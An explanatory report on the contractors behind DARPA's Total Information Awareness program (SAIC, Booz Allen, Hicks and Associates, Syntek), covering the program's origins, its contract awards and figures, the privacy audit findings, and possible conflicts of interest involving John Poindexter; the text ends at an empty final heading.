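# The Contractors Behind Total Information Awareness: SAIC, Booz Allen, Hicks and Associates, and Syntek

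## What was Total Information Awareness, and how did it grow out of contractors' work?

Total Information Awareness (TIA) was a research program of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon agency that funds advanced research by companies and universities. It aimed to build a prototype computer system to help analysts find signs of a terrorist plot in very large collections of data. People who plan an attack have to enter the country, rent cars, buy chemicals or take flying lessons. Each step leaves a record somewhere, and software that linked the records might reveal a pattern in time to prevent the attack. In the Department of Defense's *DoD News Briefing* (2002) on November 20, Pete Aldridge, the under secretary of defense for acquisition, technology and logistics, listed three parts of the project: rapid translation of foreign languages, discovery of connections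 between transactions such as visas, airline tickets and gun purchases, and tools to help analysts in different agencies reason together. DARPA would only build and test the system. If it worked, intelligence and law enforcement agencies would run it.

The program was part of DARPA's Information Awareness Office (IAO), which opened in January 2002 under John Poindexter, a retired admiral who had been President Reagan's national security adviser. The office took over several existing projects and started new ones, and TIA was meant to integrate them. Budget figures for "TIA" therefore differ widely. The Congressional Research Service's *Total Information Awareness Programs*, a March 2003 briefing for Congress, put the integration project at $10 million in fiscal 2003 and everything the office managed at $137.5 million. In May 2003 DARPA changed the name to Terrorism Information Awareness.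 Its *Report to Congress regarding the Terrorism Information Awareness Program* (2003) explained that the old name had made some people think of dossiers on U.S. citizens. Poindexter left that August, Congress cut off funding in September, and DARPA dissolved the office.

"DARPA doesn't do any of its own research," its spokeswoman Jan Walker told the Center for Public Integrity, a nonprofit investigative newsroom that traced TIA's contractors. The agency had 240 employees and a budget of about $2 billion. It finds its researchers largely through Broad Agency Announcements, open calls that describe a problem and invite proposals. The winners do the work under contract, and a DARPA program manager supervises them. A typical project involved five to ten contractors and two universities, and cost $10 million to $40 million. The call for TIA and its sister programs was BAA 02-08, which the IAO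 issued in March 2002 and planned to keep open for a year.

DARPA also hires support contractors to help its managers run projects, present them to Congress and the military, and handle incoming proposals. These contractors do no research of their own for the program. In an April 2002 news release, reproduced in SourceWatch's *Information Awareness Office*, SRS Technologies announced that it had become the IAO's single prime support contractor.

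### The four companies

Science Applications International Corporation (SAIC), of San Diego, was one of the top federal contractors, and its clients included the CIA, the National Security Agency and the Pentagon. It avoided publicity. Government Executive's *Contractor's rise shows blurred government, industry lines* (2006) repeats a company spokesman's remark that "We are a stealth company."

SAIC owned all of Hicks and Associates, a consulting firm in Arlington, Virginia. The firm's founder, Donald Hicks, had been under secretary of defense for research and engineering, according to SourceWatch's *Donald A. Hicks*, and was also a director emeritus of SAIC. In late 2002, the firm won the contract to build TIA's prototype. The Center for Public Integrity's early list of eight companies working on the program included neither SAIC nor Hicks and Associates.

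Booz Allen Hamilton, a large consulting and defense firm, did make that list. The Center counted 13 DARPA contracts to the firm since 1997, worth more than $23 million, and thought one of its awards might become the largest in TIA. Syntek Technologies, a far smaller firm, sold technical and engineering services from an office in Arlington. John Poindexter was its senior vice president until the end of 2001.

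### Genoa, 1996 to 2002

Poindexter had wanted a system of this kind for a long time. He went to the White House in 1981 as a military assistant. CSO's *The Short Life, Public Execution and (Secret) Resurrection of Total Information Awareness* (2004), a magazine article based on his own recollections, starts the story with the attempt on Reagan's life that March, which set him and others thinking about how a government might plan for crises before they happened. He chaired the White House's Crisis Pre-Planning Group and became national security adviser in 1985. The Iran-Contra affair, in which officials secretly sold arms to Iran and passed the proceeds to rebels in Nicaragua, ended his government career the next year. A court convicted him of five felonies in 1990, but an appeals court overturned the convictions in 1991 because Congress had given him immunity for his testimony.

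Poindexter spent the following years in small technology and consulting firms, one of which he helped found, and joined Syntek in 1996. That year DARPA issued an announcement seeking information technology to help officials identify future crises and find ways to prevent them. To Poindexter, it "sounded a lot like what we had been doing in the 1980s." The announcement led to Genoa, a project named after a type of headsail. Brian Sharkey managed it for DARPA, and Poindexter worked on it for Syntek, a contractor. According to *Dr. John M. Poindexter*, a career summary from Geopolitical Futures, he personally oversaw the Genoa contract at Syntek.

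Accounts differ slightly on when Genoa began. Markoff (2002), in the New York Times article *Chief Takes Over at Agency To Thwart Attacks on U.S*, reported that Poindexter was closely involved as a contractor from 1995, and CSO dates the launch of the project itself to 1997. The best evidence favors 1996. The Congressional Research Service found that funding began that year, and the earliest trace the Center for Public Integrity found of Syntek's work for DARPA is from mid-1996. Poindexter (2002), in his speech *Overview of the Information Awareness Office*, told DARPA's conference in August of that year that he had been working on Genoa for the past six years, which also points to 1996.

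Syntek earned a modest amount directly from DARPA. The Center counted nine contracts since 1997, worth $1.18 million in all, and described the firm's work on Genoa as "specialized technical and programmatic" advice. Genoa received $42 million between 1997 and 2002, according to CSO. Even if all nine contracts were for Genoa, Syntek's share was under 3 percent.

Poindexter reported on his financial disclosure forms that Syntek paid him $147,182 a year. Five years at that rate would be about $736,000, or more than 60 percent of the DARPA money that the Center counted. Other clients may have covered part of his salary, or Syntek may have earned more from Genoa as a subcontractor, which a count of direct contracts would miss. The published figures do not show whether either was the case. A former DARPA manager told Markoff that Poindexter also consulted on Command Post of the Future, a DARPA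 project to equip rooms for military planners with electronic maps and decision aids.

Genoa's software was mainly an aid to reasoning. An official who suspected a particular kind of attack could use it to look for evidence of one. An analyst could also start with scattered reports, assemble them into a diagram that suggested where they might lead, and change the diagram to test other explanations. According to the Congressional Research Service, the software was meant to help analysts in different organizations reason together better, estimate "plausible futures," and develop options for acting on them. Scarborough reported in the Washington Times article *Pentagon delivers software to assess data on terrorists* that the agencies that received the tools used them to compare and exchange interpretations of data they could already lawfully see.

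Accounts of Genoa's success differ. The Defense Intelligence Agency agreed to use it, and according to a Pentagon budget document cited in National Journal's *TIA Lives On* (2006), American forces used its products during the invasion of Afghanistan. But Poindexter later recalled that by September 2001, after some six years of work, he and his colleagues "had not been able to gain acceptance by the intelligence community."

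TIA took over Genoa's tools and its unfinished work. In his August 2002 speech, Poindexter said that some Genoa tools had already gone to users and that a successor, Genoa II, would extend the work from intelligence analysts to policymakers. TIA was to integrate both programs with projects on machine translation, link discovery and identifying people at a distance. DARPA was also testing Genoa's tools at an Army intelligence center at Fort Belvoir, Virginia, which became the main site of TIA's experimental network.

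The part of TIA that later alarmed the public, the search through records of everyday transactions, went mostly beyond what Genoa had done. Poindexter told the conference that this "transaction space" was a significant new source of data, and Genisys, the program to build databases large enough to hold it, began only in fiscal 2003. But people on Genoa already understood that they would need software to tell suspicious patterns of activity from innocent ones, according to CSO, and Poindexter had been thinking about terrorists' transactions since his time in the White House.

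### The proposal of autumn 2001

Government Executive's *Two controversial counter-terror programs share parallels* (2006), which drew on interviews with Poindexter, reports that he telephoned Sharkey, by then a close friend, on the morning of September 12, 2001. The two men lamented that they had never achieved their larger vision and decided to press DARPA to pay for a full system. The magazine's earlier profile of Poindexter, *Lightning Rod*, says the two spent the day together in an office. Both accounts would fit if they spoke by phone in the morning and met afterwards. The system they had in mind would draw on government files and also on privately held records of credit card purchases, e-mails, and reservations for flights and rental cars.

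Poindexter took the plan to DARPA's director, Tony Tether, on October 15. He called his presentation "A Manhattan Project for Counter-Terrorism" and even suggested that the team work in a secret government facility behind high fences and concertina wire. Tether liked the idea and said DARPA would fund it on the condition that Poindexter return to government to run it. Poindexter later told CSO that he had not particularly wanted to return but did so because he saw no other way to get the work started.

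Tether then brought him to Aldridge, who approved the project. The public learned about that approval a year later. At the November 2002 briefing, Aldridge said that Poindexter had "volunteered" the project to DARPA after the attacks, that Poindexter and Tether had come to him to present it, and that he had thought it worth pursuing. He said DARPA had begun to fund it because Poindexter was enthusiastic about it. Aldridge was answering a reporter who had asked why a man once convicted of lying to Congress should be in charge, so he was unlikely to give a full history. Still, he left out Genoa, Syntek and Sharkey, and mentioned no rival proposal or outside review.

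Accounts differ on whether Sharkey took part in these meetings, though his part in the idea itself is more certain. National Journal writes that he and Poindexter brought the idea to defense officials. Government Executive describes only Poindexter making the pitch in October, and Aldridge recalled only Poindexter and Tether.

Poindexter became director of the IAO on January 14, 2002. His government salary was $138,200, about $9,000 less than he had earned at Syntek.

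### A name from 1999

DARPA told Congress in 2003 that it had started TIA after September 11, which matches Aldridge's account. The Center for Public Integrity found reason to doubt this in Commerce Business Daily, the bulletin where federal agencies announced their purchases. On May 13, 1999, more than two years before the attacks, DARPA announced there that it intended to hire Integral Visuals for technical and engineering support on "Project Genoa and Total Information Awareness."

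Other evidence also points to 1999. CSO reports that someone presented the phrase in public "as early as 1999" but doesn't name the speaker. American RadioWorks, a public radio documentary unit that interviewed Sharkey after TIA ended, credits him with launching the original concept in 1999 but doesn't say where. Accounts based on Shane Harris's later book *The Watchers* say that Sharkey, then deputy director of one of DARPA's offices, used the phrase in a talk at the agency's 1999 DARPATech conference. These accounts are consistent, and there is little reason to doubt that the talk took place, but they are recollections from years later, possibly from the same few people. The procurement notice is stronger evidence because DARPA published it at the time, for a routine administrative purpose.

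Although the name had appeared in a purchase notice, the Congressional Research Service's tables show no money for the TIA system in fiscal 2001 or 2002, and list the $10 million for 2003 as a new start. The same tables show $80 million in fiscal 2001 for the projects that the IAO would later manage. DARPA created the office and the budget line after the attacks, as the official account says, but the name, the concept and much of the research came earlier. DARPA's report to Congress acknowledges that the agency had been developing technology against such threats since 1996.

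The phrase "total information awareness" was always partly a slogan. "Nobody—myself included—believes that we could ever achieve total information awareness," Poindexter told CSO, but he defended it as a long-range goal for researchers. Visual Analytics, a Maryland software developer with DARPA contracts, applied to register the phrase as a trademark.

### Sharkey's move to Hicks

None of the main press accounts of TIA says when Sharkey left DARPA for Hicks and Associates. He was at DARPA in 1999, if the story of the conference talk is right. By late 2003 he was an executive at Hicks, writing to the firm's subcontractors about the loss of TIA's funding. Government Executive's account of September 12 introduces him only as a friend with whom Poindexter had worked on early-warning systems, which suggests the collaboration was over but does not say who employed him that morning.

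If Sharkey was already at Hicks in the autumn of 2001, people from two future TIA contractors conceived the program. If he was still at DARPA, it began with one contractor and an official of the agency that would fund it. National Journal calls him a "Hicks executive," but in connection with his 2003 e-mail, so the description doesn't establish where he worked in 2001.

That label probably also explains an error in some later accounts, which say that Poindexter made his proposal with "Brian Hicks," an SAIC executive, and cite the National Journal article. The article mentions no Brian Hicks. The second proposer was Brian Sharkey of Hicks and Associates, a close friend of Poindexter's who had worked with him on earlier DARPA programs. The article also notes that SAIC was the firm's sole owner. The later accounts seem to combine Sharkey's first name with his employer's name and place him at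 the parent company. The firm's founder, Donald Hicks, also had a connection to SAIC, which may have made the mistake easier, but nothing in these accounts places him in the 2001 conversations.

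## What contracts did the companies win, and for what work?

The public learned about TIA's contracts in stages. In December 2002 the Center for Public Integrity linked eight companies to the program. Early in 2003 the Associated Press's *Researchers Working on Total Information Awareness Program* named four companies that had won contracts and gave a sum for each. A lawsuit produced the fullest records soon afterwards.

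The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy research group in Washington, had asked the Pentagon for its records on Poindexter and the IAO. The Pentagon demanded fees that EPIC called unprecedented, and EPIC sued. Almost a year after EPIC made the request, a federal district court ruled that the group was entitled to "preferred fee status" and told the Pentagon to process the request "expeditiously."

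The first documents released were letters from Poindexter telling bidders whether DARPA had accepted their proposals under BAA 02-08. EPIC (2003) counted 180 letters, including 26 approvals. The latest was dated December 4, 2002, more than three months before the call closed, so DARPA may have approved others later. The Associated Press had earlier reported, citing DARPA's spokeswoman, that the agency had received only 26 bids in all. EPIC's count is better evidence because it comes from the letters themselves. Someone probably confused the number of proposals accepted with the number received.

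The letters gave no amounts. According to EPIC, DARPA had told most bidders in its announcement to expect between $200,000 and $1 million a year. InternetNews' *Pentagon Spy Program Approves Proposals* repeated the range but left out "a year," which made the awards look much smaller than they were. EPIC's *Approved Contractors for BAA-02-08*, a table the group compiled from the government's award forms, listed the actual sums.

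### The awards

Three of the four companies had approved proposals:

| Company | Project | Date | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Booz Allen Hamilton | Assured Transition and Transformation | November 7, 2002 | $8,626,727 |
| Hicks and Associates | Information Awareness Prototype System Development | December 13, 2002 | $19,300,000 |
| Hicks and Associates | Threat-Based Adaptive Red Teaming and Experimentation | January 31, 2003 | $897,706 |
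| SAIC | Services and Applications in Support of Collaborative Evidential Reasoning | February 5, 2003 | $4,643,609 |

EPIC's table included no contracts for Syntek. EPIC separately listed, below the table, a $5,021,451 Syntek contract from a Navy aviation training center, signed on September 20, 2002, "for unspecified work." No document found so far ties the contract to TIA.

SAIC owned Hicks, and together they held awards worth up to $24.8 million. Veridian Systems, another defense contractor in Arlington, won the largest single award, $27,384,578, on December 31, 2002. Cycorp, a Texas company that specialized in searching data, won $9.9 million, more than Booz Allen.

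EPIC found amounts for 15 awards, which total about $98.9 million. The four in the table above make up a third of that. Another 11 approved proposals, including one from Raytheon, have no amount listed, so the true total could be noticeably higher.

### What the work was

BAA 02-08 invited proposals on three topics, and each proposal's control number appears to indicate its topic. If so, DARPA approved three proposals on very large databases and protecting privacy in them, 17 on tools to help people and computers reason together, and six on the prototype that would combine everything. Hicks won two of the six prototype approvals and Booz Allen won one. EPIC considered the prototype the most significant part of the program. SAIC's proposal was among the 17 on reasoning tools.

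Hicks had the central job, which the Associated Press described as studying whether TIA was feasible, working out how it would develop, and building a prototype. DARPA wanted "usable tools, rather than demonstrations," so that intelligence agencies could try them and keep the ones they liked.

Fox News (2015) gave a more practical account based on the released records, in an article that dates from 2003 despite the year now on its site. Hicks would design tests for TIA's tools over several years, help DARPA evaluate software that other contractors had written, and prepare fake databases so that DARPA could test a tool before giving it to any agent. The two descriptions are compatible, since a firm that assembles a system from other companies' parts has to test those parts.

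According to the Associated Press, contractors had so far worked only with fake data, such as telephone numbers and receipts that looked like real consumer records. Cycorp's president said his researchers had already built a system to spot calling patterns that terrorists overseas might produce.

The smaller Hicks award was for red teaming, in which a group plays the enemy. The award's title suggests that the team would invent terrorist plots, and change them as the experiments went on, to test whether TIA's tools could detect them.

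Booz Allen's work is the hardest to determine. The Associated Press reported that the purpose of its contract had not been made public. Poindexter had described the IAO's mission as the "integration and assured transition" of its programs, and DARPA uses "transition" to mean moving a technology from research to the people who will use it. The Center for Public Integrity also found the résumé of Grey Burkhart, a Booz Allen employee, who described himself as assistant program manager for putting into practice "an advanced collaborative analysis system" for the counterterrorism and intelligence communities. He identified the system as TIA. Most likely, Hicks was to build and test the prototype, and Booz Allen was to help agencies adopt it.

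SAIC's award was for software to help analysts weigh evidence together. The tools requested in the announcement would let teams model a threat, generate scenarios, analyze the risks and develop responses, and would record the reasoning so that others could criticize and reuse it. This continued Genoa's work. Veridian won a much larger award on the same topic, for software that would let analysts and decision makers form scenarios quickly and game out warnings and responses.

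### Why the figures conflict

News reports have quoted several kinds of figures for the TIA contractors' work. Some are the first installment, which is often all that DARPA commits when it signs a contract. Others are the sum on the award form for the work ordered, which may be larger, or the contract ceiling, which assumes that the government exercises every option and may be larger again. Reports have also quoted totals that cover other work.

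Booz Allen is the clearest example. The $1.5 million that the Associated Press reported also appears beside the company's name in DARPA (2003), a list of the agency's obligated funds for fiscal 2002, so it was a first installment. The larger numbers came from different records:

| Company | Figure | Reported by | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Booz Allen | $1.5 million | Associated Press | First installment |
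| Booz Allen | $8.6 million | EPIC | Amount on the award form |
| Booz Allen | $62 million | Center for Public Integrity | Ceiling over five years, with every option |
| Booz Allen | $23 million | Center for Public Integrity | Thirteen DARPA contracts since 1997 |
| Hicks | $3.6 million | Associated Press | Probably a first installment |
| Hicks | $19.3 million | EPIC | Ceiling, with options |

Two entries involve some inference. The Center did not give the title of the contract that might reach $62 million. If it was Assured Transition and Transformation, the $8.6 million probably covered an initial period and the options made up the rest. Fox News reported that Hicks's $19.3 million was a maximum, and that the actual amount depended on how much work DARPA needed. No record found so far explains the $3.6 million, but it was probably an installment, since the same article gave an installment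 figure for Booz Allen.

The Associated Press put the total at "more than $20 million," which was too low because it counted only installments for Hicks and Booz Allen. It counted the full contract amounts for Cycorp ($9.8 million) and Telcordia, a telecommunications research company ($5.2 million). With EPIC's amounts for all four, the total is about $43 million. The article also left out Veridian and several other companies that had won awards by the end of 2002.

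The often quoted figure of $88 million is the Center for Public Integrity's total for everything that eight TIA contractors had won from DARPA since 1997, five years before the IAO existed. It does not measure TIA spending, because much of these companies' business with DARPA had nothing to do with TIA. Lockheed Martin accounted for $27 million, Booz Allen for $23 million and the Schafer Corporation for $15 million. DARPA said that in fiscal 2002 it committed $4.2 million to Booz Allen for help managing an office other than the IAO and $1.6 million for work on countering underground facilities. Schafer's projects included sonar.

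The $88 million also includes nothing for Hicks, SAIC or Veridian, and it seems too low even for Booz Allen, since DARPA's list shows more than $20 million for that company in fiscal 2002 alone. These omissions are probably because DARPA often has other agencies, such as the Navy and the Interior Department, sign contracts on its behalf, and the Center may have counted only those that DARPA signed itself. The $88 million measures something different from the $98.9 million in EPIC's table, although the two amounts are close.

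### What DARPA had committed

Obligated funds are a better guide than ceilings to what a company could expect to receive. DARPA's list, dated March 31, 2003, gives each contract's program and office, and it includes these sums for the IAO (which the scanned copy renders as "lAO"):

| Company | Program | Obligated, fiscal 2002 |
|---|---|---|
| SAIC | Genoa | $2,500,000 |
| SAIC | Identifying people at a distance | $1,837,705 |
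| SAIC | Studies | $250,000 |
| Booz Allen | Genoa | $3,950,956 |
| Hicks | Integration of link-discovery software | $136,486 |

These figures are minimums. SAIC had at least $4.6 million from the IAO, more than Booz Allen and over 30 times as much as Hicks. SAIC's work on identifying people at a distance began before TIA and has no evident connection to the February 2003 award.

Booz Allen's Genoa total includes the $1.5 million first installment for its TIA contract. TIA had no budget line until fiscal 2003, so DARPA evidently started paying for it out of Genoa's money. Other winners under BAA 02-08 are also listed under Genoa, with small sums. Veridian received $288,000, about 1 percent of its $27.4 million ceiling, if this was the start of the same award. Cycorp received $240,000, about 2 percent of its ceiling. The ceilings are therefore a poor guide to what DARPA paid, especially since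 Congress stopped funding the program within a year of these awards.

Most of the spending should have come in fiscal 2003, but the records for that year are harder to use. DARPA's *FY 2003 Contracts*, a list printed in 2012, puts some of the IAO's former programs under another office. SAIC's work on identifying people at a distance, for example, appears under that office with a further $1.2 million. A total for the IAO taken from this list would therefore be too low.

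No IAO payment to Syntek has turned up in either list. The 2002 list has one "SYNTEK" entry, worth $147,017, for an Army project on future combat systems. But in the 2003 list, the same contract number belongs to a company called Sy Technology, so the 2002 entry is probably a clerical error.

DARPA sometimes paid contractors through the Navy training center that signed Syntek's $5 million contract. The 2002 list shows two such payments, neither of them to Syntek, so if DARPA was behind the contract, it apparently did not use that year's money. Syntek also helped the IAO handle proposals. It could have been paid for that work through the Navy contract in a later year or through SRS Technologies, the office's prime support contractor, though neither route is documented. SRS received at least $2.5 million from the IAO in fiscal 2002.

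### What the contracts required on privacy

Senators Charles Grassley, Bill Nelson and Chuck Hagel asked the Pentagon's inspector general to look into TIA. The resulting report, the Department of Defense Office of the Inspector General's *Terrorism Information Awareness Program* (2003), came out on December 12, more than two months after Congress had cut off most of the money. The auditors wanted to know whether DARPA had written controls into the contracts so that agencies would use the technology properly.

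They found that DARPA had bought TIA's architecture through three contracts and one other transaction agreement, a type of deal exempt from the ordinary federal procurement rules. The three contracts required no privacy work. The agreement's only privacy item was for a subcontractor to support the integration of technology for "Privacy Protection for Integrated Intelligence Operations."

The auditors gave the titles of the four jobs but didn't name the companies. Two titles are easy to match with EPIC's records: "Assured Transition and Transformation" was Booz Allen's project, and "Adaptive Red Teaming and Experimentation" was Hicks's. A third title, for a "closed-loop, end-to-end" prototype, closely follows DARPA's description of the prototype in BAA 02-08, so it was probably Hicks's main award. The last, "Component Technology Interface for TIA," matches no known award, though it slightly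 resembles Raytheon's approved proposal for a "prototyping architecture."

DARPA probably bought the prototype through the other transaction agreement. Its 2002 list has two award numbers for Hicks, and one has a "9" where an ordinary contract has a "C," which suggests such an agreement. DARPA also made the larger of its two payments under that number. If this inference is right, the only privacy work in TIA's architecture was a subcontractor's task under Hicks, and Booz Allen's contract included none.

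DARPA replied that the contracts did not need a privacy clause. Federal rules require one when a contractor designs or runs a system of records on individuals for an agency. DARPA officials said TIA's developers used only artificial data or intelligence the government had obtained legally. The procurement rules did not apply to the other transaction agreement in any case. DARPA had also paid for privacy research separately, including a project on controlling and tracking analysts' access to databases, with a projected budget of $13.8 million over three years.

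The Department of Defense Office of the Inspector General criticized DARPA for not assessing TIA's effects on privacy at the start, even though no law required it to. The auditors thought an assessment was needed because senior officials had said that law enforcement might eventually use TIA, and agencies were already trying the tools while DARPA developed them. Without one, the Pentagon might pay for a system that agencies could not legally use without expensive changes. The auditors found no privacy violations and did not accuse DARPA of breaking any rule.

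The criticism is reasonable, and DARPA's answer only partly addresses it. Artificial data protects people during an experiment, but it does not determine what an analyst can see in the finished system. The separate research might have produced safeguards later, but the three contracts did not require the companies to build them in. DARPA's director objected that the agency was not developing a system for domestic law enforcement, and that the auditors should have made it clearer that no assessment was required. But he accepted that a law enforcement organization would have to do one before using TIA's products.

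## Did these links amount to a conflict of interest?

Poindexter's tie to Syntek raises the clearest problem. His office was using the company within months of his leaving it, and federal ethics rules normally barred an official from matters involving a former employer for a year. He could have complied by stepping aside from those matters or by getting permission. No public record shows that he did either or that he broke the rules. The tie to Hicks and Associates involved more money, but it is less clear how the rules applied to it.

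### The rules in 2002

The most serious rule is 18 U.S.C. 208, a criminal statute. *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency's Ethics Program Met Federal Government Standards* (2013), a later audit of DARPA by the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General, sets out its terms. Officials may not take part in a matter that would directly and predictably affect their own finances, or those of people and organizations whose interests count as theirs, such as a spouse or a prospective employer. A salary that has ended does not count as a financial interest, but stock or deferred pay would.

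A broader regulation, 5 CFR 2635.502, deals with the appearance of bias. Officials may not work on matters involving a former employer for one year after leaving it, unless their agency authorizes them to. They should also stay out of a matter if their involvement would make a reasonable person doubt their impartiality. The agency can authorize this too, if it decides that its need for the official outweighs that doubt.

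Subpart 9.5 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation covers conflicts of interest on the companies' side. It requires contracting officers to look for cases where a company's other work could bias its advice or give it an unfair advantage, and then to avoid the conflict or limit its effects. A company may not assess its own proposals, or a competitor's, without safeguards. A company that sees other companies' confidential information while advising the government must agree to protect that information.

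### Syntek

The Center for Public Integrity reported in December 2002 that the IAO would keep using Syntek as a TIA contractor under Poindexter. In April of that year, the office's information pamphlet for companies bidding under BAA 02-08 had named Syntek as one of five firms whose staff would help with the proposals. Poindexter had left Syntek about four months before the pamphlet was published.

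In *Senator Tom Harkin's Letter to Senator Inouye*, Harkin (2003) made the same connection when he asked for a hearing on TIA. He wanted the Senate's defense appropriations subcommittee to hear from Poindexter, "who proposed the project while working for Syntek, a DARPA contractor," and now ran the office in charge of it. Harkin doubted that Poindexter was the right person to lead the project, mainly because of Poindexter's past, but did not accuse him of favoring Syntek. He also complained that the secretary of defense had not substantively answered his December 5 letter about TIA.

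The Center for Public Integrity asked about safeguards more directly in its commentary *Total information awareness* (2002): "What conflict of interest provisions are in place?" No published answer from DARPA has turned up.

For Poindexter, the one-year restriction would have lasted until about the end of 2002. It would have covered both the April pamphlet and the $5 million contract that a Navy training center signed with Syntek in September. EPIC pointed out the contract because Syntek was Poindexter's former employer, but did not claim that he had arranged it. He needed an authorization to take any part in the award if the work was for the IAO, but the contract is irrelevant to the charge if the work was for the Navy's own purposes.

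Two facts count in Poindexter's favor. According to EPIC, British Maritime Technologies owned all of Syntek. If it already did when he joined DARPA, he could not have kept shares in Syntek itself, which makes a breach of the criminal statute less likely. The Center, which had his financial disclosure forms, reported his salary and consulting income from Syntek but mentioned no future payments.

SRS Technologies was the IAO's prime support contractor, so Syntek may have worked under SRS, and SRS may have chosen it. This would weaken the conflict-of-interest charge but not refute it, because the IAO named Syntek in its pamphlet and presumably had some say in who handled its proposals.

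The public evidence does not include a notice disqualifying Poindexter from matters involving Syntek, or an authorization from a superior allowing him to work on them. EPIC's request to the Pentagon covered Poindexter himself, but the first batch of records included neither document. Ethics agreements often stay in an agency's files, so the lack of a public copy is weak evidence that he never made one.

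### Hicks and Associates

None of TIA's main critics seems to have made the conflict-of-interest charge about Hicks in print at the time. The charge comes from combining contract records, which show that Poindexter's office chose Hicks to build the prototype, with later reporting that identified Brian Sharkey, Poindexter's friend and partner in proposing the system, as a Hicks executive.

Poindexter's name is on the decision letters. EPIC's *Freedom of Information Act Gallery* (2003) displayed one under the caption "Contract Approval Signed by John Poindexter." EPIC wanted to reveal who the contractors were, and it did not mention Sharkey.

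The letters are weak evidence of Poindexter's role in choosing the contractors. He sent rejected bidders a form letter saying that DARPA had evaluated their proposals under the announcement's "criteria and process." The letters include no scores or reviewers' names, so they show that he announced the decisions but not who made them. EPIC identified another DARPA official, Douglas Dyer, as the author of the announcement, so Poindexter was not running the competition alone. Still, it would be surprising if the head of the office had no say in who built the system he had proposed.

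Hicks did face competition. At least 21 proposals on the prototype topic failed, judging by their control numbers, and most of the rejection letters are dated August 6, 2002. The losing bidders included General Dynamics, Northrop Grumman, the research institute SRI and the Applied Physics Laboratory at Johns Hopkins University. Many of them offered something much narrower than Hicks did. One of Carnegie Mellon University's proposals was for software to find and translate signs in photographs or video. But at least two proposals look like direct rivals to Hicks's bid, "Terrorist Surveillance System Prototype" from Capital Technology Information Services and "Information Awareness" from General Dynamics. Without the evaluations, there is no way to tell whether Hicks's bid was better.

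The ethics rules apply less clearly to Hicks than to Syntek. Friendship is not a financial interest, and there is no evidence that Poindexter had worked for Hicks or owned any part of it or its parent, SAIC. Without such ties, neither the criminal statute nor the one-year restriction would have covered him. The general test of impartiality might have, because a reasonable person could well doubt that an official would fairly judge a bid from the firm of a close friend who had helped him conceive the program. The safe course was to let someone else choose or to get written permission to take part. It is not known whether Poindexter did either.

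Sharkey also faced restrictions as a former DARPA official. The law bars former officials for life from trying to influence the government, on a new employer's behalf, about a matter they worked on personally and substantially while in office. The ban lasts two years for matters that were only under their responsibility during their last year in office. A new competition for TIA's prototype opened in March 2002. If Sharkey had left DARPA by then, it is not obvious that either ban would have applied, even though the idea for TIA grew out of Genoa. His departure date would help settle this, but it is unknown.

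The best argument for Hicks is that Sharkey knew the subject better than almost anyone outside the government. Under the procurement rules for development work, it is normal for an agency to choose firms that have done the most advanced work in a field, and the resulting head start is considered unavoidable rather than unfair. That is a good reason to let Hicks compete, but it doesn't explain why Poindexter should have been involved in judging the result, if he was.

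### Companies that helped to assess proposals

According to the Center for Public Integrity, five of the eight TIA contractors it had identified were "involved in evaluating future contracts": SRS Technologies, Syntek, CACI, the Schafer Corporation and Adroit Systems. In its pamphlet, the IAO described a narrower role for the firms' staff, who would help with "the logistics of administering proposal evaluation" and give "advice on specific technical areas."

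Logistics may have meant little more than tracking paperwork. Technical advice is closer to judging bids, since an official without expertise in a subject may simply accept an adviser's view of a bid. The Center's wording is a little too strong, but its concern was reasonable.

One danger was that an adviser would favor its own company. EPIC's table, which offers a partial check on this, lists none of the five firms among the approved proposals. They may have been barred from bidding, chosen not to bid, or bid and lost. The table also leaves out subcontractors, so it can't show whether any of the five had a stake in a winning team.

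The other danger was that the firms would learn their competitors' plans, since some proposals came from companies they might compete against for other work. The procurement rules called for agreements to protect such information. In its account of the pamphlet, the Center mentions neither confidentiality terms nor a bar on competing, and no other published account of TIA establishes whether DARPA imposed them. Because the pamphlet named the firms, bidders could at least know who might see their proposals.

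In its commentary, the Center also raised a concern about contractors that had commercial clients, and asked what limits there were on their reuse of information they received. DARPA's spokeswoman, Jan Walker, told the Center's reporters that the agency negotiated limits on commercial use case by case. She added that commercial applications of DARPA research kept the government's costs down. Her answer is fair for technology that a company develops for DARPA, but it does not cover information that a company picks up while helping to assess someone else's bid.

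Outsiders could find it hard to tell contractors from government staff. Walker had to explain that Grey Burkhart of Booz Allen, TIA's self-described assistant program manager, was not a government employee. Burkhart's résumé also said that he had studied new laws and executive orders for a Booz Allen homeland security team and assessed how they would affect the firm's "current and future business." This is ordinary work for a consultant, and Booz Allen was not one of the five firms named in the pamphlet. But critics understandably wanted to know whose interests such people were serving.

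DARPA could hardly have managed without outside help, since its budget came to more than $8 million for each person on its staff. Other DARPA offices used support contractors too, but TIA's case was unusual because one of the five firms had recently employed Poindexter, who headed the office running it.

### Saffron Technology

Poindexter joined the board of Saffron Technology, a software company, in September 2000. One month later, according to the Center, Saffron announced that it had received DARPA funding for Genoa, the project he was then working on at Syntek. The Center presented these facts together but did not say that he had helped Saffron get the money.

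He was not a government official in 2000, so the rules on officials' finances and former employers did not apply to him. Any conflict would have come from Syntek's advisory role on Genoa. If Syntek advised DARPA on which companies to fund, one of its senior executives sat on the board of a company that stood to gain from that advice, and the contracting officer should have known about it. If Syntek had no part in choosing Genoa's contractors, the charge has little basis.

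The timing proves little, although it looks suspicious at first. An agency usually needs more than a month to review a proposal and negotiate an award, so DARPA had probably chosen Saffron before Poindexter joined the board. The company may have recruited him because it was about to work on Genoa. But he could also have been in talks with Saffron while DARPA was deciding. The Center gave neither the size of the award nor the date of DARPA's decision.

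The conflict question would be more serious if Poindexter kept shares in Saffron or stayed on its board after he took over the IAO in January 2002. He then controlled Genoa, and with either tie the criminal statute would have barred him from decisions that affected the company. The Center did not report whether his disclosure forms listed an interest in Saffron. EPIC's table shows no approved proposal from the company under BAA 02-08.

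### DARPA's case for hiring Poindexter

DARPA looks for people with strong ideas and funds them to pursue those ideas. Its website said at the time that the best program managers had always been "freewheeling zealots." The Department of Defense Office of Inspector General later wrote that managers usually come for three to six years and then return to industry. The auditors noted that this revolving door increases the risk of conflicts of interest but that government ethics policy does not prohibit it.

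By those standards, it was normal for DARPA's director to fund Poindexter's idea on condition that he come and run it. Few others knew the work as well. This is a good defense of the appointment, but a much weaker one of what Poindexter may have done about Syntek or Hicks once in office, because an agency that recruits from its own contractors needs rules about former employers and colleagues more than most agencies do.

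### Whether anyone investigated

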